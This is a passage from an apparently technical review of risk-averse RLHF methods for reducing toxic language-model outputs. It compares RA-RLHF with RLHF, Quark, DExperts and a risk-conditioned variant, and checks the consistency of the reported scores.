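Supervised fine-tuning on clean text should make toxic completions less likely. It slightly improved the tails for reviews and Jigsaw, but on RealToxicityPrompts it worsened both the tail and the overall average, which fell from 3.58 to 3.15. RA-RLHF had to make up that loss before it could improve on the base model. Chaudhary and colleagues don't discuss this result.

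One possible cause is how they separated clean from toxic items. They set the boundary at a Perspective score of 0.5 and apparently applied it to the prompt's score, since their two sets together contain about 21,700 toxic items and the full dataset has about 22,000 toxic prompts. But half of the dataset's 100,000 full sentences are toxic, so at least 28,000 of the 78,000 non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. If the supervised training used whole sentences with clean openings, over a third of its "clean" text could have been toxic by the end, which would have taught the model to turn harmless beginnings into toxic sentences.

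### The larger model

The ranking was the same for GPT-J on the review task. The prompt-tail score was −2.67 for the base model, −1.51 with RLHF and −1.11 with RA-RLHF. The experiment used only one seed, and RA-RLHF's lead of 0.40 over RLHF is about as large as the spread between GPT-2 runs on the same task, so this is weak evidence that the method scales to larger models.

Limited computing power also changed the experiment. Chaudhary and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To save memory, they measured the KL penalty against a fine-tuned GPT-2 instead of a version of GPT-J. They cut the batch size from 128 to 8, and a 24-hour limit on the server stopped training after 70% of the data. If α was again 0.4, they would have kept four rollouts from each of the last batches. These constraints may explain why both methods improved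 the tail less on GPT-J than on the much smaller GPT-2.

### Quark and DExperts as baselines

Quark learns from completions at every score level. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, repeat three steps:

1. Generate completions with the current model, score them and add them to a pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into five equal groups, each with its own marker token.
3. Train the model to predict the text in each group when it sees that group's marker, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model.

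At test time, the model gets the marker for the best group, so it imitates the highest-scoring text. The bad completions are still useful in training because the model learns from them what the other markers mean.

The comparison between Quark and RA-RLHF is loose. Chaudhary and colleagues used published Quark models based on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, more than six times as many as their own GPT-2. Quark's toxicity model was trained on Perspective scores but tested with toxic-bert, whereas RLHF and RA-RLHF were trained and tested with the same classifier. Quark's sentiment model was also trained with a different classifier, on prompts from general web text instead of film reviews. Quark may have benefited on the toxicity task because Lu and colleagues trained it on 85,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, which probably included many of the test prompts. Even so, it scored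 about the same as ordinary RLHF there, at 2.59 against 2.56. These differences could easily account for RA-RLHF's lead of 0.24, or hide a larger one.

DExperts needs no training of the main model. At each step, the method of Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combines the probabilities of three models:

new probability ∝ P · (P⁺/P⁻)ᵃ

P comes from the main model, P⁺ from an "expert" trained on good text and P⁻ from an "anti-expert" trained on bad text. The exponent *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. If the expert gives a word a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%, then with *a* = 2 the word's probability falls by a factor of 16 before rescaling. Because the adjustment compares the expert with the anti-expert, it can lower the probability of a word that is harmless in itself but often leads to toxic text.

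To test DExperts, Chaudhary and colleagues used ordinary GPT-2 as the expert and a published anti-expert. This setup is close to a reduced version of DExperts that Liu, Sap and colleagues tested, in which the main model also serves as the expert. On negative prompts, the reduced version produced positive continuations 4.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the full version with large helpers. The near-zero effect of DExperts in the RA-RLHF experiments is therefore little evidence against the full method.

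Both earlier papers measured toxicity in a way that is closer to the tail of outputs. They sampled 25 completions for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and counted the prompts with at least one toxic completion, according to Perspective:

| Method, on GPT-2 Large | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% |
| DExperts, reduced version | 19.1% |
| DExperts, full version | 12.8% |
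| Ordinary PPO | 4.4% |
| Quark | 3.5% |

PPO here optimizes the average score, with no risk-averse component. It still removed more than 90% of the occasional failures on these prompts, although Perspective scores were used for both training and evaluation. Optimizing the average can evidently reduce rare toxic completions when the prompts are harmless. RA-RLHF has no published result on this measure, so any advantage it has over PPO on harmless prompts is unknown.

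Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare completions in pairs. Raters found Quark less toxic than the base model in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When comparing Quark with PPO, they rated each less toxic in 12% of comparisons, so they did not notice the difference Perspective measured. Chaudhary and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and readers might also find it hard to notice their method's improvements over RLHF.

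### Fluency, variety and length

RA-RLHF slightly raised perplexity, meaning that the models became worse at predicting ordinary clean text:

| | Base model | Supervised | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 44.0 | 39.6 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 21.6 | – | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 174.1 | 122.8 | 147.3 | 155.2 |

RA-RLHF's perplexity is 4% to 7% higher than RLHF's. On RealToxicityPrompts, it remains below the base model's because supervised training had first lowered perplexity by 51 points. RLHF then reversed about half of that reduction, and RA-RLHF about five-eighths. For Jigsaw, Chaudhary and colleagues report only that perplexity stayed below the base model's.

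They take the perplexity figures as a sign that RA-RLHF writes coherent text, but the measure doesn't test this directly. A model could predict a fixed set of clean, human-written text well and still write nonsense after an insult. Lu and colleagues, and Liu, Sap and colleagues, instead use a larger language model to compute the perplexity of the generated text. This comes closer to measuring fluency, though repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

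The variety of the output differed little between RLHF and RA-RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues measured it by counting the distinct words, pairs of words and triples of words in the output and dividing each count by the output's length. On RealToxicityPrompts, the figure for single words fell from 0.912 with RLHF to 0.905 with RA-RLHF, while those for pairs and triples barely changed. On Jigsaw, the figure for pairs rose from 0.922 to 0.956. These values are so high that they were probably calculated for each completion separately. In the DExperts experiments, which pooled 25 completions per prompt, the base model's single-word figure was 0.58. If so, a model that gave the same polite sentence in response to every prompt would still score well, provided the words within that sentence varied.

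Throughout training, completions from the RA-RLHF model were about as long as those from the RLHF model, or longer. Together with the variety scores, this suggests that the RA-RLHF model did not collapse into very short answers or a single repeated compliment.

### How much the risk level matters

Chaudhary and colleagues varied α only on film reviews. With a warm start of 30 iterations, the averages over 5,000 test prompts were:

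| α | Mean score, all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Lowering the setting from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the mean score by 0.17, and lowering it again to 0.2 raised the score by only 0.02. Each step also raised perplexity by about 1.1 points. This fits the trade-off between score and perplexity that Chaudhary and colleagues describe. But they report no spread for these settings, and the perplexity of RA-RLHF in the main review experiment had a standard deviation of 0.93 across seeds. The direction of these changes is therefore plausible, but their size is uncertain.

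The soft-risk schedule also makes the three settings more alike than their α values. Over the whole run, training uses 73% of rollouts at α = 0.4, 69% at α = 0.3, and 64% at α = 0.2.

Chaudhary and colleagues also report no prompt-tail score or CVaR for the different risk levels, although α should affect these tail measures most. Their published settings don't include the α they used for RealToxicityPrompts. A developer who wanted fewer toxic completions couldn't use these results to choose between an α of 0.2 and 0.4.

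## Can one model serve several risk levels?

RA-RLHF builds its risk level, α, into the model's weights, so a developer who wants a different level has to train again. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. In their experiments, this model scores about as well as separate models trained for each level. But some of their reported scores are mathematically impossible, so the result needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

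### Why leave the choice until after training?

Liu and colleagues argue that a medical or legal assistant needs a small α, because even a rare harmful answer may be unacceptable. A tool for casual conversation or creative writing can use a larger one. With RA-RLHF, each product would need its own training run.

Developers may also not know the right risk level in advance. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares fixed values of α in a small grid world where wind can turn the agent off course. As conditions became more dangerous, the average result across all values moved towards that of the worst value, so most values did badly.

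The idea of giving α to the model comes from robotics and games. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a single controller for a simulated car and drew a new α at random at the start of each episode. With a small α, the car waited for wider gaps in traffic, which reduced collisions but made each manoeuvre slower. They had first tried a much larger penalty for collisions, but the car then often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

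*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding*, Tulane University's page for the project behind the risk-conditioned method, describes a related plan to train a range of models with different risk levels, pick a few representative ones and combine them to suit each user.

### The objective and its two updates

Let G be a completion's score after the KL penalty, R − β·log(π/π_ref). Liu and colleagues maximise

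E[CVaR_α(G | x, α)]

where the average runs over prompts x and over risk levels α drawn at random. With a small network η(x, α) supplying the threshold in the threshold formula, the quantity they actually maximise is

E[η(x, α) − (η(x, α) − G)₊/α]

Training updates the weights of both the threshold network and the language model. In the threshold network's update, each completion that scores above the threshold pushes it up with a strength of 1, and each completion that scores at or below the threshold pushes it down with a strength of 1/α − 1. At α = 0.2, each downward push is four times as strong as each upward one, so the threshold settles at the VaR, the score that a fifth of the completions fall below.

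In the language model's update, the weight on a completion's ∇log π is η − (η − G)₊/α, with a further β/α subtracted if the completion is in the tail. For the ten-score batch from earlier, with α = 0.3, a threshold of 1 and no KL penalty, the weights are:

| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 or higher (eight completions) | +1 |
| −2 | −9 |
| −4 | −15.67 |

This update uses every rollout, whereas RA-RLHF discards the better ones. The threshold η is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it acts as a baseline, and the expected update is the exact CVaR gradient. Subtracting the batch mean from these weights gives the capped-score version described earlier, up to a constant factor. RA-RLHF can single out the least bad completion in the tail for reinforcement, but this update doesn't.

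The threshold network averages the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and passes the result, with α, through two small layers. Averaging loses word order, so two prompts with the same words in a different order get the same threshold at a given α. If the network ignored the prompt entirely, it could at best learn one shared threshold for each α, and the objective would become the pooled CVaR. The method therefore optimises something between the pooled CVaR and the average of the per-prompt CVaRs, depending on how well the network predicts each prompt's threshold.

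Each training round uses 8 prompts with 32 completions each. At α = 0.1, about three of the 32 fall in the tail. A full run of 10,000 rounds generates 2.56 million completions, about 70 times as many as the Jigsaw run of Chaudhary and colleagues.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that training converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the weights improves the objective to first order. They measure distance from such a point with a substitute for the squared gradient that handles the kink at the threshold. This measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound by a factor of ten. The main assumptions are that samples are independent, that the penalised scores and the gradients of log π are bounded, and that the threshold and the penalised score change smoothly with the weights.

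The theorem doesn't rule out blindness to success, because a stationary point need not be a good model and can also result from a flat tail. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps and applies to a randomly chosen checkpoint, whereas the experiments use PPO and the final checkpoint.

Theorem 3 concerns risk levels that the model never saw in training. Suppose that its CVaR is within ε of the best achievable at every training level, and let h be the largest gap between neighbouring levels. Then at any level in between, it is within

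ε + 2Lh

of the best achievable. The constant L limits how fast CVaR can change with α. The proof assumes that the log-probability of any completion changes at a limited rate as α changes.

For the levels used in the experiments, this bound is too loose to be informative. L is at least the range of possible scores divided by the smallest training level. With levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, L is at least ten times the range, so 2Lh is at least four times the range, which is more than any model could miss the best score by. Reducing 2Lh to 5% of the range would take more than 300 training levels. Theorem 2 also doesn't give a value for ε, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

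The experiments suggest that far fewer levels are enough. On a harmfulness task, a model trained at only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scored within 0.05 of the five-level model at every level in between. A model trained at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 did well up to 0.4 but scored 0.18 lower than the five-level model at 0.8, which is outside its training range. The theorem doesn't cover levels outside the training range.

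### Three ways to give the model α

The simplest way is to write the risk level into the prompt. Liu and colleagues add a short instruction that states α and asks the model to minimise the average safety cost of its worst responses. In the prompt-conditioned version, they also train the model with this instruction in the prompt.

The other two ways change the weights. The original weights W stay frozen, and the model adds a mixture of five learned corrections:

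W + 2·(m₁B₁A₁ + … + m₅B₅A₅)

Each product BₖAₖ is a low-rank update, as in LoRA. A small gating network turns α into the mixing weights m₁ to m₅, which are positive and sum to one. The gate is learned because the effect of α is uneven, and small values matter most. One version applies the correction only to the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores. The other applies it to the attention layers, which determine how each token draws on earlier ones.

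| | Extra parameters, Pythia-70M | Extra training time | Extra parameters, Pythia-2.8B | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | 8% | none | 4% |
| Final layer | 2.03 million (2.9%) | 15% | 2.11 million (0.08%) | 8% |
| Attention | 0.74 million (1.05%) | 8% | 19.68 million (0.7%) | 25% |

The final-layer version adds about the same number of parameters to both models because most of them depend on vocabulary size. The attention version's parameter count grows with the model's width and depth. Both outperformed the prompt version. Liu and colleagues use the attention version for their main results because it did slightly better than the final-layer version.

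They present the method as a way to avoid storing several models, but a developer could also do this by keeping one frozen model and five LoRA updates, one for each risk level. Five updates of the same rank on the same layers would take as much space as the five corrections here. The method saves more in training time. At 1.4 hours per 1,000 updates, training the conditioned model for 10,000 updates on Pythia-70M takes about 14 hours, while five fixed-level runs of the same length would take 65. The conditioned model also covers risk levels between those five.

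### Results at levels the model had not seen

The main experiments use Pythia-70M, an open research model with 70 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2. The three tasks are film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and Safe-RLHF, in which the model answers requests covering 19 categories of harm. Liu and colleagues train with five random seeds and test at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, values not used in training. For each test prompt, they sample 64 completions and average the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α.

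On RealToxicityPrompts, the score is minus the toxicity probability from toxic-bert, so −0.105 at α = 0.2 means an average toxicity probability of 10.5% among the worst fifth of completions:

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.460 | −0.440 | −0.420 | −0.400 |
| Base model with α in the prompt | −0.390 | −0.360 | −0.320 | −0.280 |
| Mixed logits | −0.138 | −0.114 | −0.101 | −0.093 |
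| Attention version with one correction | −0.132 | −0.108 | −0.096 | −0.088 |
| Best of five RA-RLHF models | −0.105 | −0.097 | −0.091 | −0.082 |
| Risk-conditioned model | −0.105 | −0.096 | −0.090 | −0.083 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.091 | −0.079 |

The risk-conditioned model scores within 0.004 of the models trained for each level. At α = 0.2, the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.04, which is larger than the gap between any two trained methods. The methods are easier to tell apart on Safe-RLHF. At α = 0.2, the conditioned model scores 8.54 and mixed logits score 7.20, with standard deviations below 0.2. The conditioned model leads the best of the five RA-RLHF models there by at most 0.06, which is too small to be meaningful.

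A single cautious model performs almost as well as the conditioned model on two of the tasks. The RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1 comes within 0.003 of the conditioned model at all four risk levels on RealToxicityPrompts, and within 0.06 on Safe-RLHF. The gap is sizeable only on film reviews, where it is 0.11 at α = 0.8.

Mixing logits means running the RA-RLHF models trained at the two nearest risk levels and averaging their raw token scores. Liu and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose a cautious model gives a safe reply 98% of the time, a less cautious one gives an unsafe reply 98% of the time, and both give a balanced reply 1% of the time. An even mixture, applied to whole replies, raises the balanced reply only to about 5%, because it is rare in both models. This matters only if a middle risk level requires behaviour that neither model shows.

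The version with one correction serves as a control. Its mixing weight is always 1, so α doesn't affect the model, which is a single fixed model trained on a range of risk levels. At α = 0.2, it scores 0.027 lower than the five-correction model on RealToxicityPrompts and 1.20 lower on Safe-RLHF. Some of that difference could come from having fewer parameters, but increasing the number of corrections from 5 to 16 improved Safe-RLHF scores by only 0.4% on average.

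Liu and colleagues also tested whether α changes the model's behaviour by varying the α they gave it while always measuring the worst 20% of completions. Raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 increased the average toxicity probability in that tail from 10.5% to 15.6% and lowered the Safe-RLHF score from 8.55 to 6.12. The scores peak near α = 0.2, as the theory predicts, because that setting targets the same worst 20% that they measured.

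### Scores that cannot be right

The number of completions in each tail allows a check on the fixed-level models, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the α used in testing. With 64 completions, the tail holds 39 at α = 0.6 and 52 at α = 0.8. On film reviews, the score is a probability between 0 and 1. For the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report averages of 0.69 and 0.89 at these two levels. The 13 completions that join the tail between them would therefore have to average

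(52 × 0.89 − 39 × 0.69)/13 = 1.49

A probability can't exceed 1. Drawing fresh completions for each level would add noise, but far too little over a large test set to explain the excess. The same model also fails the check on RealToxicityPrompts, where the completions that are added between α = 0.4 and 0.6 would need a negative toxicity probability.

The reported standard deviations across seeds are also odd. For the base model, they are 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16 at the four levels on both Safe-RLHF and film reviews, and the RealToxicityPrompts figures round to the same values. Safe-RLHF scores are on a much wider scale than a probability, so there is no reason for the standard deviations to match.

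The larger models give similar scores for conditioning and fixed-level training, but these results are not independent support. With Pythia-2.8B on RealToxicityPrompts at α = 0.2, the conditioned model scores −0.102, against −0.101 for RA-RLHF trained at that level. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues tested only on Safe-RLHF, the figures are 8.68 and 8.63. But on Pythia-2.8B, all 84 scores for the base model, the prompted model and the five fixed-level models equal the Pythia-70M scores plus a constant for each dataset, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. For Llama, the 28 corresponding differences all lie between 0.11 and 0.13. Separate experiments on models of such different sizes would not produce this pattern.

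The check on tail averages doesn't apply to the risk-conditioned model, because its behaviour changes with α. Its scores on the larger models don't follow the constant pattern and could be correct. But the claim that it matches fixed-level training depends on the comparison scores, which are unreliable. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

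The comparison with RA-RLHF would be somewhat doubtful even if the scores were correct. Liu and colleagues ran RA-RLHF with its default settings. If those settings included the original run lengths, the RA-RLHF models trained on less than 2% as many completions as the conditioned model.

### A second opinion from a language model

The classifiers that scored these tests also supplied the training scores, so a model could do well by exploiting their mistakes. As a separate check, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. The table shows how often each alternative beat the risk-conditioned model, based on Pythia-70M, at α = 0.2:

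| Alternative | RealToxicityPrompts | Safe-RLHF | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| Base model with α in the prompt | 0.2% | 1.1% | 33.4% |
| Mixed logits | 28.2% | 23.4% | 39.5% |
| Best of five RA-RLHF models | 50.1% | 41.5% | 48.8% |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | 49.3% | 56.4% | 51.2% |

Gemma's ratings and the classifier scores give broadly the same ranking. On Safe-RLHF, Gemma's ratings also suggest that a model shared across risk levels performs worse than one trained for a single level, since the model trained at α = 0.2 won 56.4% of comparisons with the shared model, although its classifier score was only 0.04 higher. The film-review figures are less informative, because the task rewards positive sentiment and Gemma rated safety.

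A language model's rating is not a human judgement, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of human ratings as a limitation. For future work, they suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the scores of the worst ones. This would measure the tail directly but would need many ratings per prompt.

### How should a developer choose α?

Someone still has to choose α for a model that accepts any value. Liu and colleagues offer no rule for this and say that none is generally accepted in other fields that use CVaR. Regulators sometimes set the level, and otherwise analysts usually try several values and compare the results. Liu and colleagues also mention inferring a person's α from a series of observed choices by finding the value that best explains them.

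They say that studies of energy systems often use values of α between 0.01 and 0.1. Most of that range is below the lowest level they used in training. Extending the method to 0.01 would take much more computation, since 32 completions per prompt would usually include none from the worst 1%. Their bound on the squared error of the gradient also grows roughly as 1/α², so it would be about 100 times larger at 0.01 than at 0.1.

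It is also unclear how a larger α would help the user. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but they measure neither effect. Even at α = 1, the model would still be trained to lower its average toxicity, as in ordinary RLHF, so raising α doesn't permit more toxic text in these tasks. It would do little for a fiction tool that needs a foul-mouthed villain. α could trade caution against usefulness only if the score included usefulness.

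The Pythia-2.8B examples in Liu and colleagues' paper fit this concern. When asked how to poison a boss, the model refuses at all four test levels, but the score falls from 4.53 at α = 0.2 to −2.29 at α = 0.8. The lowest-scoring reply adds that poison should be made under a licensed professional's supervision, which makes the reply less safe than the others but no more useful. With one reply per level, these examples are weak evidence of typical behaviour.

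Changing what a model may write requires a different kind of control from α. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow written safety rules that a customer supplies. Its example rules for a game studio allow slurs, threats and graphic fights but not severed limbs. Such rules define what counts as harm for a product, while α sets how much weight the worst cases get once a classifier has defined harm. The fiction tool needs written rules, and a medical assistant might need both the rules and a suitable α.

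### Who should be able to change it?

An adjustable risk level lets a user make the model less cautious, which Liu and colleagues call the method's main ethical risk. They recommend that providers limit the range of α through safety policies, control who can change it, and monitor its use. For medical, legal and emergency services, they would restrict users to a tested range, log each choice, and add external filters and human oversight.

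Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people, such as a customer's safety experts, can submit written rules, which the provider reviews and edits before use. End users get a version with the approved rules already in place and cannot access the adjustable model. A provider could similarly choose α, compute the mixture of corrections, add it to the weights and release an ordinary model with no setting to change. The version that takes α in the prompt is harder to protect, because a user could type a second instruction with a different α.

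The risk setting can do only limited damage if the reported scores are roughly right. With α at 0.46, the worst fifth of completions on RealToxicityPrompts had an average toxicity probability of 15.6%, compared with 46.0% for the base model. Anyone who has the weights can make the model far more toxic than the setting does by fine-tuning it on toxic text.

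## Do the gains come from risk aversion?

RA-RLHF scored higher than ordinary RLHF both on average over all prompts and on the prompt tail. This is odd, because a risk-averse method should give up some average performance to protect the worst cases. RA-RLHF may simply have moved further from its reference model or learned faster in a short run, in which case RLHF with other settings might have matched part of its gain. Models trained at different risk levels show a pattern closer to real risk aversion, but some of their scores can't be right.

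### Why a higher average is surprising

Chaudhary and colleagues report average scores over all prompts for two comparisons between the methods, with one training seed each:

| | RLHF, all prompts | RA-RLHF, all prompts | Gain, all prompts | Gain, prompt tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 1.01 | 1.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Ordinary RLHF maximises E[R] − β·KL. Suppose that model M achieves the maximum and N is any other model. N's penalised average can't be higher than M's, and rearranging that statement gives

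mean(N) − mean(M) ≤ β·(KL(N) − KL(M))

If the two models are equally far from the reference, the right-hand side is zero, so N can't have a higher mean than M. N can have the higher mean only if it is further from the reference than M is.

A small example shows what risk aversion should do. Suppose a reference model's completions score 4 half the time, 1 in 30% of cases and −4 in 20%:

| Model | Share scoring 4 / 1 / −4 | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | KL |
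|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% / 30% / 20% | 1.50 | −4.00 | 0 |
| Best mean at this KL | 71% / 23% / 6% | 2.84 | −0.43 | 0.12 |
| Best CVaR at this KL | 60% / 36% / 4% | 2.63 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Risk-averse, moved further | 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% | 2.88 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

At equal KL, the risk-averse model has a better tail but a lower mean. The last model beats the second on both measures, as RA-RLHF beat RLHF, but only because it moved almost twice as far from the reference model.

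So either RLHF had not reached the maximum of its objective or RA-RLHF moved further from the starting model. If RLHF had converged with β at its usual starting value of 0.2, RA-RLHF's lead of 0.29 on RealToxicityPrompts would require its KL to be at least 1.45 higher than RLHF's, a difference of about a quarter of the target KL of 6 used in the other GPT-2 runs. Luck may account for some of the lead, since RLHF's tail score on this seed was below its three-seed average.

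The inequality applies to the training prompts, of which 30% are toxic, while half the test prompts are. It therefore doesn't rule out a model that loses on the training average but gains on the test average by improving on toxic prompts and getting worse on harmless ones. To produce a test gain of 0.29 this way, the model would have to gain at least 1.0 on toxic prompts and lose at least 0.4 on the rest. The reported scores don't fit this pattern, because the tail gained only 0.39, and unless it holds more than 74% of the test prompts, the prompts outside it must have gained too.

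The gain on film reviews was also broad, which would not happen if the method sacrificed average performance to improve the tail. If a tenth of the prompts are in the tail, their gain of 0.40 contributes 0.04 to the overall gain of 0.23, so the other prompts gained about 0.21 on average.

### Did RA-RLHF move further from its reference?

The results tables don't include the trained models' KL, but they do include perplexity on clean human text, which is a rough substitute. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token, so its rise since supervised fine-tuning measures how much less probability a model gives that text. For GPT-2, the rise on film reviews is 0.11 with RLHF and 0.18 with RA-RLHF. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is 0.18 and 0.23. By this measure, RA-RLHF moved further from the supervised model than RLHF did, by 60% on reviews and 29% on RealToxicityPrompts.

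The difference in KL on RealToxicityPrompts is 0.053 per token, or about 1.7 over a 32-token completion. This number isn't directly comparable with the 1.45 above, because KL is measured on the model's own completions instead of a fixed human text. But the two numbers are similar in size, so extra movement could plausibly explain the whole lead.

Among the four settings of RA-RLHF that Chaudhary and colleagues tested on film reviews, those with higher perplexity also have higher mean scores. At equal KL, a smaller α should lower the mean or leave it unchanged, but here the mean rises. The simplest explanation is that more aggressive settings move the model further along a single curve of mean score against KL. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might follow a similar curve, but the published results don't include such runs.

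The training curves are ambiguous. RA-RLHF's average classifier score rose above RLHF's, but its average penalised return per token fell below RLHF's. This would happen if RA-RLHF moved further from the reference model, because the larger KL penalty would outweigh the higher score. Chaudhary and colleagues instead attribute the lower return to high-return completions being dropped as the batch shrinks, which would also lower the average.

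For GPT-J, even the perplexity argument fails, because the reference model was a fine-tuned GPT-2. On the clean reviews, the reference has a perplexity of 39.6 and the original GPT-J has 21.6, an average difference in log-probability of 0.6 nats per token. If the difference is similar on GPT-J's own completions, the KL for a 48-token completion starts at about 29 nats instead of zero. The penalty would then pull GPT-J towards a weaker model. RA-RLHF's slightly higher perplexity could mean that it drifted from the original GPT-J or that it moved closer to its reference.

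### What else could raise the average?

Practice on hard examples is a plausible cause of the gains. Many completions of favourable prompts already score well, so RLHF spends part of each batch on text with little room to improve. RA-RLHF gradually drops those completions. Chaudhary and colleagues say shrinking the batch lets the model "focus on hazardous prompts with the worst returns". Training on these prompts may also improve the model's output on easier ones, which would explain why the gain was so broad.

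Training on the worst completions can raise the mean reward at equal KL only if ordinary RLHF has not converged, because a converged RLHF model already has the highest mean reward possible at that KL. RLHF probably had not converged in these runs, since the GPT-2 review and Jigsaw runs made about one pass over the training prompts and the GPT-J run covered only 70% of them. If so, selecting bad completions would raise the mean faster, and a longer RLHF run might catch up.

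Whitening may add to the effect. If scores are normally distributed, the worst fifth of a batch has less than half the spread of the whole batch, so after whitening, a one-point difference in score counts about twice as much as it would in the full batch. The KL penalty on the kept rollouts grows by the same factor, but the discarded rollouts no longer contribute to it.

The β controller, which uses only the kept rollouts, probably matters less. Even by the last of the 164 iterations after the warm start in the review run, it could have lowered β by at most a third. It could also have raised β.

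### How to separate these explanations

Each explanation suggests a different control experiment:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Greater distance from the reference | Train both methods at several values of β and compare them at equal KL |
| Unfinished training | Run ordinary RLHF for longer |
| Practice on hard prompts | Run RLHF on full batches with a larger share of toxic prefixes |
| Smaller batches | Keep the same number of rollouts as RA-RLHF, chosen at random |
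| The β controller | Measure KL on all 128 rollouts in both methods |

The comparison at equal KL is the most important. It needs fresh completions of the same test prompts from every model, because a KL measured during RA-RLHF training covers only the kept rollouts. Researchers could then plot the mean and the CVaR against KL for each method. If risk aversion works as intended, RA-RLHF's CVaR curve will be above RLHF's, and its mean curve will be at or below RLHF's. If the two methods have the same curves, RLHF with a weaker KL penalty would have done just as well.

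*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to this standard. It modifies direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. It evaluates reward and drift from the reference model together, and reports a better balance between them on film reviews and two sets of assistant prompts. But its risk term limits departures from the reference model, so the result provides little evidence about training on the most toxic outputs.

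### The same method at different risk levels

A cleaner design is to change only α. Liu and colleagues trained separate RA-RLHF models at five risk levels and tested each on the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its completions. These are their scores on the narrowest and broadest tails, with Pythia-70M:

| Trained at α | RealToxicityPrompts, worst 20% | Worst 80% | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Worst 80% |
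|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | −0.126 | −0.082 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | −0.174 | −0.083 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | −0.238 | −0.084 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 cuts the average toxicity probability of the worst 20% from 29.2% to 10.5%, a difference of nearly six standard errors. Over the worst 80%, toxicity falls only from 9.4% to 8.6%, which is well within the noise.

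The model trained at 0.9 is one of those whose scores fail the arithmetic check described earlier. On this task the violation is small. It would disappear if the toxicity were 12.8% instead of 12.1% in the worst 60%, and 9.6% instead of 9.4% in the worst 80%. The models trained at 0.1 and 0.7 pass the check, allowing for rounding, so they make a safer comparison. Of the 64 completions per prompt, 13 are in the worst 20% and 52 in the worst 80%. Subtracting one group from the other gives the average for the 39 in between:

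| Average toxicity probability | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 13 completions | 23.8% | 10.5% |
| Next 39 completions | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| All 52 | 8.4% | 8.6% |

The gains seem to come from risk aversion. The worst completions became much less toxic, the better ones became somewhat more toxic, and the average hardly changed. Moving further from the reference would not explain this, because ordinary training that goes further should lower toxicity in both groups. If the scores are right, α affects which completions improve, and reducing toxicity in the tail increases it elsewhere.

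The Safe-RLHF results show a similar shift, but they also repeat the original puzzle. On the worst 80%, the model trained at α = 0.1 beats the one trained at α = 0.9 by 0.40, even though 0.9 is much closer to the tested level. The model trained at α = 0.8 scores 9.21, which is 0.47 more than the one trained at 0.9. Changing α from 0.8 to 0.9 should not make that much difference, which suggests that something went wrong in the runs at 0.9.

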